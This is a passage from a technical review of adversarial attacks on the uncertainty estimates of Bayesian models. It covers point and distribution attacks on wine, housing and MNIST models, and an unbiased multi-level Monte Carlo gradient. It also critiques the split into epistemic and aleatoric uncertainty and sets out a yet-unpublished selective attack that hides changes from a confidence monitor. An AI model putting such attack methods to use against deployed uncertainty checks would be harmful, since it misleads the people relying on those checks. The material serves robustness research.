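In the distribution attack, the attacker picks a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's prediction. The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

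$$\min_{x'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The target's own entropy doesn't depend on $x'$, so this is the same as minimising the average of $-\log p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})$ over outcomes drawn from the target. The gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid \mathcal{D}}\,[\nabla_{x'}\, p(y \mid x', w)]}{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid \mathcal{D}}\,[p(y \mid x', w)]}\right].$$

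Two independent samples do not help here, because the formula contains a ratio of averages. Even if the estimates of the numerator and denominator are each right on average, their ratio generally is not.

The bias appears even when the posterior has only two equally likely parameter settings. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 0.1 under the first setting, with a gradient of 0.1, and a probability of 0.9 under the second, with a gradient of 0. The true ratio of the average gradient to the average probability is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. An attacker who samples one setting gets a ratio of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the estimate averages 0.5. It averages 0.30 with two samples, 0.17 with four and 0.12 with eight. For large numbers of samples, the bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, but it never reaches zero.

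Arce and colleagues remove it with a technique that Goda, Hironaka and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs*, developed for choosing informative experiments. MLMC stands for multi-level Monte Carlo. The true value equals the first estimate plus all the later corrections, and in the example this sum is

$$0.1 = 0.50 + (0.30 - 0.50) + (0.17 - 0.30) + (0.12 - 0.17) + \dots$$

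An attacker cannot compute infinitely many corrections, but can estimate their sum by picking one at random. The attacker picks correction $\ell$ with probability $\omega_\ell$, computes it from samples, and divides the result by $\omega_\ell$. A correction picked one time in ten is therefore multiplied by ten, so the average over many draws approaches the full sum.

The method works only if the corrections shrink fast enough. Goda and colleagues compute each correction as the ratio for its full set of samples minus the average of the ratios for the two halves, which cancels much of the random error. The average squared correction falls as $2^{-\beta\ell}$, where $\beta$ can be as high as 2, while the number of samples doubles at each level. If level $\ell$ is chosen with probability proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$, the average number of samples is finite if $\tau > 1$, and the variance is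 finite if $\tau < \beta$. Reusing only one half of the samples would probably give $\beta = 1$, which leaves no valid $\tau$. For $\tau = 1.5$ and one sample at the first level, an estimate needs about 2.21 samples on average.

Arce and colleagues tested their estimates on a linear model, where the exact gradient is known, and found them centred on the right values. Their experiments do not include a comparison with a plain estimate that uses a large fixed sample, so it is unclear how much the correction improves the attack in practice. An attacker does not need the correction against a deep ensemble, because the average over all five members can be computed exactly.

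### How much room a linear model leaves

In Bayesian linear regression with a known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive distribution is normal, with

$$\text{mean} = x^{\top}\mu_n, \qquad \text{variance} = \underbrace{x^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

Here $\mu_n$ contains the estimated coefficients and $\Lambda^{-1}$ is their posterior covariance, which is large if the data leave the coefficients uncertain. The epistemic part grows with the square of the input's distance from the origin.

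Suppose the posterior covariance is the identity matrix $I$, the noise variance is 1 and the input has length 1. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can lengthen the input to 1.5 or shorten it to 0.5. The table shows the epistemic variance plus the noise variance at each input length, for this model and for one with a tenth of the posterior variance.

| Posterior covariance | Moved inward | Original input | Moved outward |
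|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \cdot I$ | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 |
| $0.1 \cdot I$ | 0.025 + 1 = 1.025 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.225 + 1 = 1.225 |

The uncertainty span is 2 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. More data therefore protect the variance of a linear model, because they shrink the only part of it that the attacker can change. The attacker can also raise the variance more than lower it, since moving outward adds 1.25 in the first row and moving inward removes 0.75.

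In their first simulation, Arce and colleagues fitted a model with two independent features to 700 observations, so each coefficient had a posterior variance of only about 0.0014. An attacker would have to move the input to about 46 units from the origin to quadruple the total variance, whereas nearly all the training inputs lie within 4 units. Arce and colleagues therefore switched to a dataset of ten observations, which puts the posterior covariance close to that in the second row of the table. The attack then moved most inputs away from the training data, as in the molecular search of Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues, but it still did not quadruple the variance for an input near the centre.

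They also report that an attack is still possible with a large dataset if the features are highly correlated. The data then contain little information about what happens when one feature rises and the other falls, so the posterior variance stays higher in that direction. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and a correlation of about 0.98, an attack with $\varepsilon = 2$ raised the variance but also unintentionally shifted the mean. The formula suggests that the rise was small. The posterior variance in the direction with little information should be about 0.01, so a move of this size could add at most about 0.07 to a total variance of 1, while the attacker's target was 4.

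Moving the mean is much easier, because its sensitivity doesn't shrink as data accumulate. A perturbation along $\mu_n$ moves the mean the most, by $\varepsilon\|\mu_n\|_2$. Arce and colleagues report that a perturbation of 0.2 moved the mean from −0.5 to 1.9. With their stated coefficients of −1 and 2, however, the formula allows a move of only about 0.45, so the reported change probably comes from a different scale or setting.

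For Gaussian processes, which fit curves instead of straight lines, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) derives bounds on the mean and variance over a whole region of inputs. An attacker with access to the training data can also change $\Lambda$. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes how deleting or copying training records can raise or lower the posterior variance of a chosen coefficient.

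### When an input change moves the aleatoric estimate

Arce and colleagues write that changing the inputs cannot influence aleatoric uncertainty. This is true for their linear models, because the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the same for every input, but not for the many networks that predict the noise level from the input.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) sets out the difference. A network with input-dependent noise has two outputs, a prediction $f(x)$ and a noise level $\sigma(x)$, and it learns both by minimising

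$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(y_i - f(x_i))^2}{2\,\sigma(x_i)^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma(x_i)^2\right].$$

A high noise level reduces the penalty for a large error, but the second term penalizes predicting high noise everywhere. After training, $\sigma(x)$ has a gradient with respect to the input, so an attacker can raise or lower it with PGD.

Suppose the network has learned $\sigma^2(x) = e^{a + b^{\top}x}$, with $\|b\| = 2$ and a noise variance of 1 at the original input. A perturbation of length 0.5 along $b$ raises the variance to $e \approx 2.72$, and the opposite perturbation lowers it to 0.37. If the noise really depends on the input, more data would not shrink this range, because $b$ converges to its true value rather than to zero. Extra data therefore do not protect this aleatoric estimate as they protect the epistemic estimate in the linear model.

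The claim does hold for the true randomness, rather than the model's estimate of it, because reporting false measurements of a wine does not change the wine.

Current methods keep this dependence on the input. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) proposes adding a noise output to a trained network. This output is computed from the network's internal features and fitted on data held back from training. An attacker can compute its gradient with respect to the input through those features. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2023) uses explanation methods to find the input features that influence a predicted variance. An attacker would want to change these features first.

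No published attack seems to target the noise output of a Bayesian regression network specifically. The forecasting networks that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked compute both a mean and a noise level from past values, but the attacks targeted averages such as the expected return on a share. The same method would attack the variance if it targeted the averages of $y$ and $y^2$ instead.

### Results on regression

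Arce and colleagues attacked linear models on three public datasets: quality scores for 4,898 white wines, heating needs of 768 buildings, and median house values in 20,640 Californian districts. The target of the point attack was twice the average value in the training data. The target of the distribution attack was a normal distribution with twice the original mean and four times the variance. Each cell of the table gives the results at budgets of 0, 0.2 and 0.5.

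| Dataset | Point attack: distance of the mean from its target | Point attack: error against the true values | Distribution attack: KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94, 4.07, 1.39 | 0.90, 2.04, 4.75 | 20.02, 11.31, 8.41 |
| Energy | 5.96, 4.94, 3.52 | 0.80, 1.38, 2.90 | 31.51, 24.44, 15.84 |
| Housing | 2.27, 0.36, 0.025 | 0.80, 2.31, 2.37 | 4.00, 0.82, 0.89 |

The point attack clearly works, especially on house values. Arce and colleagues take the falling KL divergence as evidence that the distribution attack manipulates uncertainty, but the numbers mostly reflect the mean. For two normal distributions with the same mean, of which the target has four times the variance, the divergence is

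$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{4}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.81 .$$

Before the attack, the variance therefore accounts for only about 0.81 of the divergence of 20.02 for wine, and the wrong mean accounts for the rest. For house values, the attack reduces the divergence to 0.82 and 0.89, almost exactly what would remain if the mean had reached its target and the variance had not changed, as the linear formula predicts for such a large dataset.

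A second experiment on the wine data used a Bayesian neural network with three hidden units, whose posterior was sampled with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. In the scenario, a winery reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency. The value of a bottle is $e^{y^2/100}$ minus production costs, where $y$ is the quality score, so a small gain in quality adds more value to a good wine. The expected value was about 1.4 with the true measurements, and a point attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ raised it to the winery's target of 3.

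The one-step attack used for comparison needed a larger perturbation budget and gave less stable results. It changes each of the 11 measurements by the full $\varepsilon$, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about $3.3\,\varepsilon$, so the comparison at equal $\varepsilon$ favours it.

In the distribution attack on this network, the winery aimed for twice the mean quality and four times the variance, with $\varepsilon = 0.7$. The predicted probability of a score above 7.5 rose from nearly zero to more than 0.9, and the variance increased noticeably. The increase in variance is better evidence of a change in epistemic uncertainty than the KL table, because the network's noise level doesn't depend on the input. The extra variance must therefore come from differences between the predictions of the parameter samples.

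Such a false declaration might be noticed. In one example with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the attack lowers a measurement of 0.006 by 0.133, to below zero. If the measurements are scaled so that 0 is the lowest value in the data, the winery would be declaring less of that substance than any wine in the dataset contains, and a simple range check would catch it. When the budget instead limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attack alters only 6 of the 11 measurements and uses more than half the budget on one of them. Arce and colleagues suggest protecting such influential measurements first.

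### Results on digits and letters

For classification, Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST digits, using variational inference. They used images of the letters A to J from the notMNIST dataset as OOD inputs. Without an attack, the averaged prediction had low entropy for most digits and higher entropy for letters, so an entropy threshold could separate the two.

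The attacks raised the entropy for the digits and lowered it for the letters. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, they nearly removed the difference between the two groups. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, would change each pixel by about 0.018, or fewer than five intensity levels in an 8-bit file. In a test of selective prediction on equal numbers of digits and letters, the attacks sharply reduced accuracy at every threshold.

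Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, but the attacks raised it only on familiar images and lowered it only on unfamiliar ones. Separating the effect of direction from that of familiarity would require running both attacks on both sets of images.

The point and distribution attacks were about equally good at lowering the entropy of letters, but the distribution attack was better at raising the entropy of digits, probably because of the shape of the objectives. When the network is almost certain of a digit, the softmax function is nearly flat, so the squared distance that the point attack minimises has a very small gradient. The distribution attack uses the KL divergence, whose logarithm cancels this flattening, so it starts with a large gradient.

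In classification, the distribution attack also closely resembles earlier ones. If the target gives every class equal probability, the attack minimises the under-confidence loss that Ledda and colleagues published in 2024, applied to the averaged prediction. If the target puts all the probability on the class the model already predicts, the attack has the same objective as their stabilising attack. The distribution attack adds general targets, the application to regression and the unbiased gradient.

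Both attacks depend only on the averaged prediction, so they target total uncertainty rather than its aleatoric or epistemic part. The experiments record only the entropy of that average. In a classifier, the entropy of each sampled prediction also changes with the input, so the claim that inputs cannot influence aleatoric uncertainty doesn't hold for the MNIST network either.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

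An attacker who doesn't know the exact model can average over several candidate models. Arce and colleagues give each candidate a prior probability and draw a candidate at random for each sample in the gradient estimate. The attacker can update these probabilities after observing the real model's outputs.

In their main test, they computed attacks on a single substitute for the wine network, without this averaging. The target value was again 3. If the starting value was 1.4, as before, an attack that changed nothing would miss the target by 1.6.

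| What the attacker lacks | Distance from the target at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| The network's architecture | Close to 0, as with full knowledge |
| The 4 least predictive of 11 measurements | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 4 most predictive measurements | 1.36 |

Keeping the architecture secret gave almost no protection. Arce and colleagues describe even the attack that lacked the most predictive measurements as reasonably effective, but it covered only about 15% of the distance. Distribution attacks showed a similar pattern. Only the attacker with the seven worst measurements did much worse than a fully informed one, and the attacker with the seven best even did better at small budgets.

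In a simulation with a linear model, the attacker had a different sample of data from the same source and assumed a different prior. Attacks on the mean worked at small budgets, but no attack on the variance succeeded at any budget. One likely reason is that two samples from the same source give similar coefficients, so the attacker knows which way to push the mean. The directions in which the coefficients remain uncertain depend more on the particular observations, especially when there are few of them.

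### Larger Bayesian models

All these models are tiny by current standards, so the results are limited evidence about practical systems. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) moved on to convolutional Bayesian networks, but still on MNIST. An attack that maximised entropy with a budget of 2 reduced an undefended network's accuracy only from 96% to 89%, whereas ordinary PGD reduced it to 6%. On the wine data, the entropy attack increased the typical prediction error from 0.75 to 15.63, slightly more than PGD did. In regression, moving an input to where the parameter samples disagree probably also moves it to where their average prediction is badly wrong.

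Better sampling of the posterior does not seem to solve the problem. *Attacking Bayes* found that even networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow method, were highly susceptible to attacks.

Researchers now also apply Bayesian methods to large language models. They usually keep the original weights fixed and treat only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter, as uncertain. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports higher accuracy than its competitors on five of six commonsense reasoning tests, and better calibration on some. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares its adapter with MC dropout, ensembles and several Bayesian alternatives, using ten samples per answer for the sampling-based methods.

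No one appears to have published an attack on the predictive distribution of a model this large. The gradient formulas would still apply to the vectors that represent the words, but a perturbed vector usually matches no real word. An attacker who can only type a prompt would instead have to search for changes in wording, as Obadinma and Zhu did to attack stated confidence.

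## Whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be moved separately

An attack on a Bayesian model's averaged prediction changes the total uncertainty but does not control how it is split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Some attackers would want to control the split. In active learning, for example, a system chooses which inputs people should label next, and it often chooses those with high epistemic uncertainty because their labels should improve the model most. An attacker who converted an input's epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty would make the system treat the input as noise and skip it. If a hospital program orders a repeat scan for aleatoric uncertainty and calls a specialist for epistemic uncertainty, the same attack would make it order a repeat scan when it should call a specialist.

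### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose an ensemble of two networks assigns two classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Each prediction has an entropy of 0.88 bits and their average has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference, 0.12 bits, is the epistemic part. The table shows this pair of predictions and five other pairs that a perturbation might produce.

| State of the ensemble | Outputs | Averaged softmax | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Total (bits) |
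|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (0.7, 0.3), (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Both undecided | (0.5, 0.5) twice | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both nearly certain | (0.99, 0.01) twice | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Certain of opposite classes | (0.99, 0.01), (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Both leaning the same way | (0.7, 0.3) twice | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
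| One certain, one leaning | (1, 0), (0.78, 0.22) | (0.89, 0.11) | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

If an attack makes both networks undecided, the 0.12 bits of epistemic uncertainty become aleatoric. If it makes them nearly certain of opposite classes, 0.80 bits of aleatoric uncertainty become epistemic. A monitor that compared the averaged confidence score before and after the attack would not detect either change, because the score stays at 0.5. It would detect the attack that makes both networks nearly certain of the same class, which raises the score to 0.99 and lowers both kinds of uncertainty.

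None of these three attacks changes one component alone, but the last two rows of the table show cases where only one changes. When both networks lean towards the same class, the epistemic estimate falls to zero and the aleatoric estimate stays at 0.88 bits. When one network is certain of a class and the other leans towards it, the aleatoric estimate falls by half a bit and the epistemic estimate does not change.

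The confidence score changes in both of these cases, and with two classes it has to. If an attack changes the epistemic part by $\Delta$ and the aleatoric part by at most $\tau$, their sum changes by at least $|\Delta| - \tau$. With two classes the confidence score determines that sum, so an attacker who changes one component can hold either the average prediction or the other component fixed, but not both.

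With three classes, a selective attack can leave the confidence score unchanged. Suppose the two networks output (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4), so they have the same most likely class but different runners-up. The aleatoric part is 0.97 bits and the epistemic part is 0.40 bits. If the attack changes the second network's output to (0.6, 0.4, 0), the epistemic part drops to 0, while the aleatoric part, the label and the confidence score of 0.6 stay the same. The total uncertainty does change, falling from 1.37 to 0.97 bits.

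The two parts also cannot sum to more than $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes. The two-class ensemble in the table starts at this maximum, so an attacker cannot raise either part without lowering the other.

### A selective attack as a constrained problem

Let $U_e$ be the mutual information and $U_a$ the average entropy of the single predictions. A selective attack on the epistemic estimate solves

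$$\min_{\delta}\; \gamma\, U_e(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} |U_a(x+\delta) - U_a(x)| \le \tau, \\ \bar p_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \ge \bar p_c(x+\delta) \ \text{ for every class } c, \\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 to lower the estimate and −1 to raise it, $\tau$ is the tolerance for the other component and $\hat y$ is the original label. Exchanging $U_e$ and $U_a$ gives a selective attack on the aleatoric estimate.

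This specification follows from the definitions, but no published attack appears to implement it. The closest is the minimum variance attack of Ledda and colleagues, which targets the networks' disagreement but does not constrain their average entropy. The attack of Tuna and colleagues raises dropout variance, also without constraining the aleatoric part. In their 2024 paper, Ledda and colleagues wrote that all other leading attacks on uncertainty relied on aleatoric estimates from single networks.

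An attacker could solve the problem with PGD by adding a penalty whenever $U_a$ leaves its tolerance. Another way is to remove from the epistemic gradient the part that would also change the aleatoric estimate:

$$g = \nabla U_e - \frac{\nabla U_e \cdot \nabla U_a}{\|\nabla U_a\|_2^2}\,\nabla U_a .$$

A small step along $g$ changes the epistemic uncertainty $U_e$ but, to first order, not the aleatoric uncertainty $U_a$. The attacker has to step along $g$ itself, because PGD's usual step keeps only the sign of each entry and would bring back some of the change in $U_a$.

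If the two gradients point in the same or exactly opposite directions, $g$ is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. This happens in the two-class ensemble above because its total uncertainty is at a maximum, where the gradient of the total is zero and the gradients of the two parts are therefore equal and opposite. The table shows that selective changes exist further away, so the attacker should start from a random point within the budget.

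With MC dropout, $U_a$ varies between sets of runs on the same image. The tolerance has to be larger than this variation, or the attack will reject good perturbations at random.

### Measuring the leakage

The simplest measure of leakage is the change in the component that should have stayed fixed, divided by the change in the target:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|\Delta U_a|}{|\Delta U_e|}.$$

It is 0 when both networks end up leaning the same way and 1 when both become undecided. When both become nearly certain, it is about 6.7, because that attack mostly removes aleatoric uncertainty.

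*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses percentages instead, in a test without an attacker. It replaces between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty, then divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means perfect separation and 1 means none. The paper counts anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

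Percentage changes can make an attack look more selective than it is. When both networks become undecided, the epistemic estimate falls by 100% and the aleatoric one rises by 13%. For an attack on the epistemic part, this gives a ratio of 0.13, well below 0.3, even though all the lost epistemic uncertainty has reappeared as aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers should therefore report the changes in bits as well.

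It should also measure leakage image by image, since rises and falls would cancel in an average over the test set. Random noise of the same size would serve as a baseline. The most informative result would be a curve of the largest epistemic change the attacker can achieve at each tolerance $\tau$. If the curve drops to zero as $\tau$ shrinks, that attack cannot move the epistemic estimate alone within its budget.

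### Objections to the entropy split

All of this assumes that the standard decomposition is valid. Smith and Gal favoured mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

The main example is a model that has no information about the probability of a class, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible, but the decomposition gives 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. A model that allows only the values 0 and 1, each equally plausible, gets the full 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, even though it has more information because it has ruled out any randomness in the label.

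Wimmer and colleagues also show that mutual information can change when the predicted probabilities shift but stay equally far apart. If the two networks in the ensemble move from probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the first class to 0.95 and 0.55, the mutual information rises from 0.12 to 0.17 bits, while the predictive variance stays at 0.04. An evaluator using mutual information would report a successful under-confidence attack on epistemic uncertainty, while one using variance would report no effect.

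Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before a model has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even when the label is a coin toss. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that, with ideal measures, this difference would at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The average entropy used in practice is not even a bound, because it depends on the model's current distribution over possible label probabilities.

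Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B, and the training data contain only A. The labels of A are coin flips, while all B inputs share one label, set in advance by a single hidden coin toss. The mutual information for B stays at 1 bit however many examples of A the model sees, but one labelled example of B reduces it to zero. This uncertainty is epistemic as measured by mutual information, but not under the usual definition, because more training data of the same kind would not remove it.

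Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. In the hospital example, more scans from the same machine might not reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty about scans from another machine.

If training leads every network in an ensemble to the same predictor, their disagreement falls to zero even when the true epistemic uncertainty is positive. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat. If the networks instead fit one fixed dataset exactly, Young's analysis gives a variance proportional to the square of a setting that scales their random starting weights, so changing this setting changes the reported variance even though the data stay the same. An attack that changes an ensemble's disagreement may therefore be acting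 on a by-product of training.

Two works from 2025 reject the two-way division more broadly. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that popular definitions of the two kinds contradict each other and proposes a spectrum of uncertainties tied to practical tasks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that two terms are too few for the distinct quantities researchers want. It defines uncertainty in terms of the decision to be made, as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance for squared-error loss and the entropy for logarithmic loss. How much of it is reducible depends on the learning method and on how one gathers new data.

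On this view, mutual information only estimates how far a prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited data, and the estimate is often poor when data are few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which mutual information still picks better training examples than total entropy does, perhaps because it tracks how much could be learned about the parameters from the next label. An attacker could therefore sabotage active learning by manipulating mutual information, whether or not it measures epistemic uncertainty.

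### How far estimators separate the two on clean data

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the largest test of separation in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They took twelve methods that produce several predictions or a distribution over predictions, split the entropy for each ImageNet validation image into epistemic and aleatoric parts, and computed the rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 when both parts put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

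Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains few ambiguous images and models have higher epistemic uncertainty about them as a result. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the models' epistemic estimates, from a related decomposition, with disagreement among human annotators. The correlation was at most 0.45, so the decomposition itself seems to cause much of the remaining correlation.

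An ordinary network's softmax output and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, had a correlation of only 0.15. The distance was unrelated to annotators' disagreement and was the best of the tested methods at detecting corrupted images. However, as its designers proposed it, the method needs examples of unfamiliar images for tuning, and here those examples had the same corruptions at the same strength as the test images. Its advantage disappeared when the corruptions became stronger.

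*Position*, a 2025 paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes from the same kind of evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can't be split exactly. Aleatoric estimates detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic ones do, and epistemic estimates predict annotators' disagreement about as well as aleatoric ones do.

Wimmer and colleagues changed one source of uncertainty at a time and estimated both kinds with ensembles of ten networks and with Laplace approximations, which fit a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as they increased the share of MNIST or CIFAR-10 training images from 1% to 100%, even though the randomness in the labels does not depend on the number of images. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric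 estimate rose, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low.

The method can also affect which uncertainty estimate changes. Wimmer and colleagues trained models to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. The Laplace approximation raised almost only its epistemic estimate, as it should for unfamiliar shapes, while the ensemble raised both. When the rectangles were made more nearly square, which should mainly add aleatoric uncertainty, the ensemble behaved roughly as expected, but most of the increase under the Laplace approximation was in the epistemic estimate.

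*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) shows that a small dropout network underestimated epistemic uncertainty on the noisy side of an artificial dataset whose other side had little noise. This is probably partly because total uncertainty over $K$ classes cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits. With two classes, an average entropy (the aleatoric estimate) of 0.9 bits leaves at most 0.1 bits for the epistemic part, however little the model knows. An attacker who raises the aleatoric estimate far enough therefore suppresses the epistemic one without targeting it.

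Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that learning one kind of uncertainty during training affects the other, and that aleatoric estimates are unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs. Ensembles separated the two kinds better than the other methods compared, but Mucsányi and colleagues' results suggest that even ensembles do not separate them well enough.

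A high correlation between the two estimates across clean images does not prove that a selective attack would fail. Height and weight are correlated across adults, but a person can gain weight without growing taller. Similarly, an attacker who controls thousands of pixel values might find a change that no natural image contains and that moves only one estimate. Unlike the correlation, the gradient $g$ directly tests whether this is possible for small changes to a particular image. Conversely, one perturbation could move both estimates even if their correlation on natural images is low.

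Published attacks also leave open whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be moved separately. For example, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* measures how both shift under attack, but the attacks are designed to change CLIP's answers and don't hold either kind of uncertainty fixed.

### The case for keeping the division

Researchers who still separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty mostly accept that the division is imperfect. Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy split a modelling convention, since it depends on which model is used and, as in the house-sale example, on which input features are included.

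Heiss and colleagues think that ignorance and conflict, the two cases in Wimmer and colleagues' objection, should both count as very high epistemic uncertainty, and that it seldom matters in practice which ranks higher. They add that networks tend to be overconfident far from the training data, so when ensemble members are certain of different classes, this is usually a sign of an unfamiliar input rather than evidence of low noise.

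Their calibration method, JUCAL, adjusts the two parts with two constants. If $f_m$ is the logit vector of network $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average over the ensemble, the adjusted prediction is

$$p_m = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature that mainly changes the aleatoric part. The constant $c_2$ scales the networks' disagreement around their average. JUCAL sets both constants to the values that give the true labels of held-out data the highest probability. Ordinary temperature scaling has only one constant, so it cannot raise one kind of uncertainty and lower the other.

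If all the networks agree, $c_2$ has no effect and $c_1$ changes only the aleatoric part. At the opposite extreme, the networks in the table's two-network ensemble favour different classes equally strongly, so $\bar f$ cancels out and only the ratio $c_2/c_1$ matters. Setting either $c_1$ to 0.18 or $c_2$ to 5.4 makes these networks nearly certain of opposite classes and raises the epistemic part from 0.12 to 0.92 bits. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that no calibration method can adjust one kind of uncertainty in complete isolation.

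Even so, JUCAL's two constants reduced the loss on text classification by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods, and shrank the set of answers needed to cover the true label with high probability by up to 20%. With ten times as much training data, the epistemic estimate of ensembles of 50 models fell on all six datasets, while the aleatoric estimate usually did not fall systematically. The two estimates should behave this way, whereas in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments the aleatoric estimates fell.

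For regression, *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) separates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by training one network to learn the mean, then another to learn the noise, and finally a Bayesian neural network.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) offer a formal guarantee in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. They consider a model that predicts from an X-ray a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The scans with this prediction might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not. With one label per scan, "yes" and "no" are equally common in both cases, so no method can tell the cases apart if the model cannot distinguish the scans. With two independent labels per scan, the labels disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

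Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if its predicted mixture of label distributions matches the real mixture among all inputs that receive the same prediction. The aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over those inputs. For some entropy measures, two labels per input are enough for this to hold approximately. Because the method needs more than one label per input, it can use scans labeled by several doctors but not outcomes that happen only once per patient.

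The guarantee gives the two numbers a clear meaning, but it doesn't protect against an attack, because it holds only on average over inputs from the same source as the calibration data. An attacker chooses which inputs to perturb, and could move an ambiguous scan into the group of scans that the model treats as a mixture of clear cases. If such scans are rare in the calibration data, the average would barely change, but the estimate for that patient would be wrong.

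### What a successful attack would be evidence of

The evidence on clean data limits what an attack on an "epistemic" output can show. Suppose an ensemble's epistemic and aleatoric estimates have a rank correlation of 0.95 on clean data, and an attack lowers the mutual information, which is the epistemic estimate. The attack has exposed a weakness in that estimator, but the estimator was already failing to isolate lack of knowledge. The result is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty as a concept, or about whether a better estimator would resist the attack.

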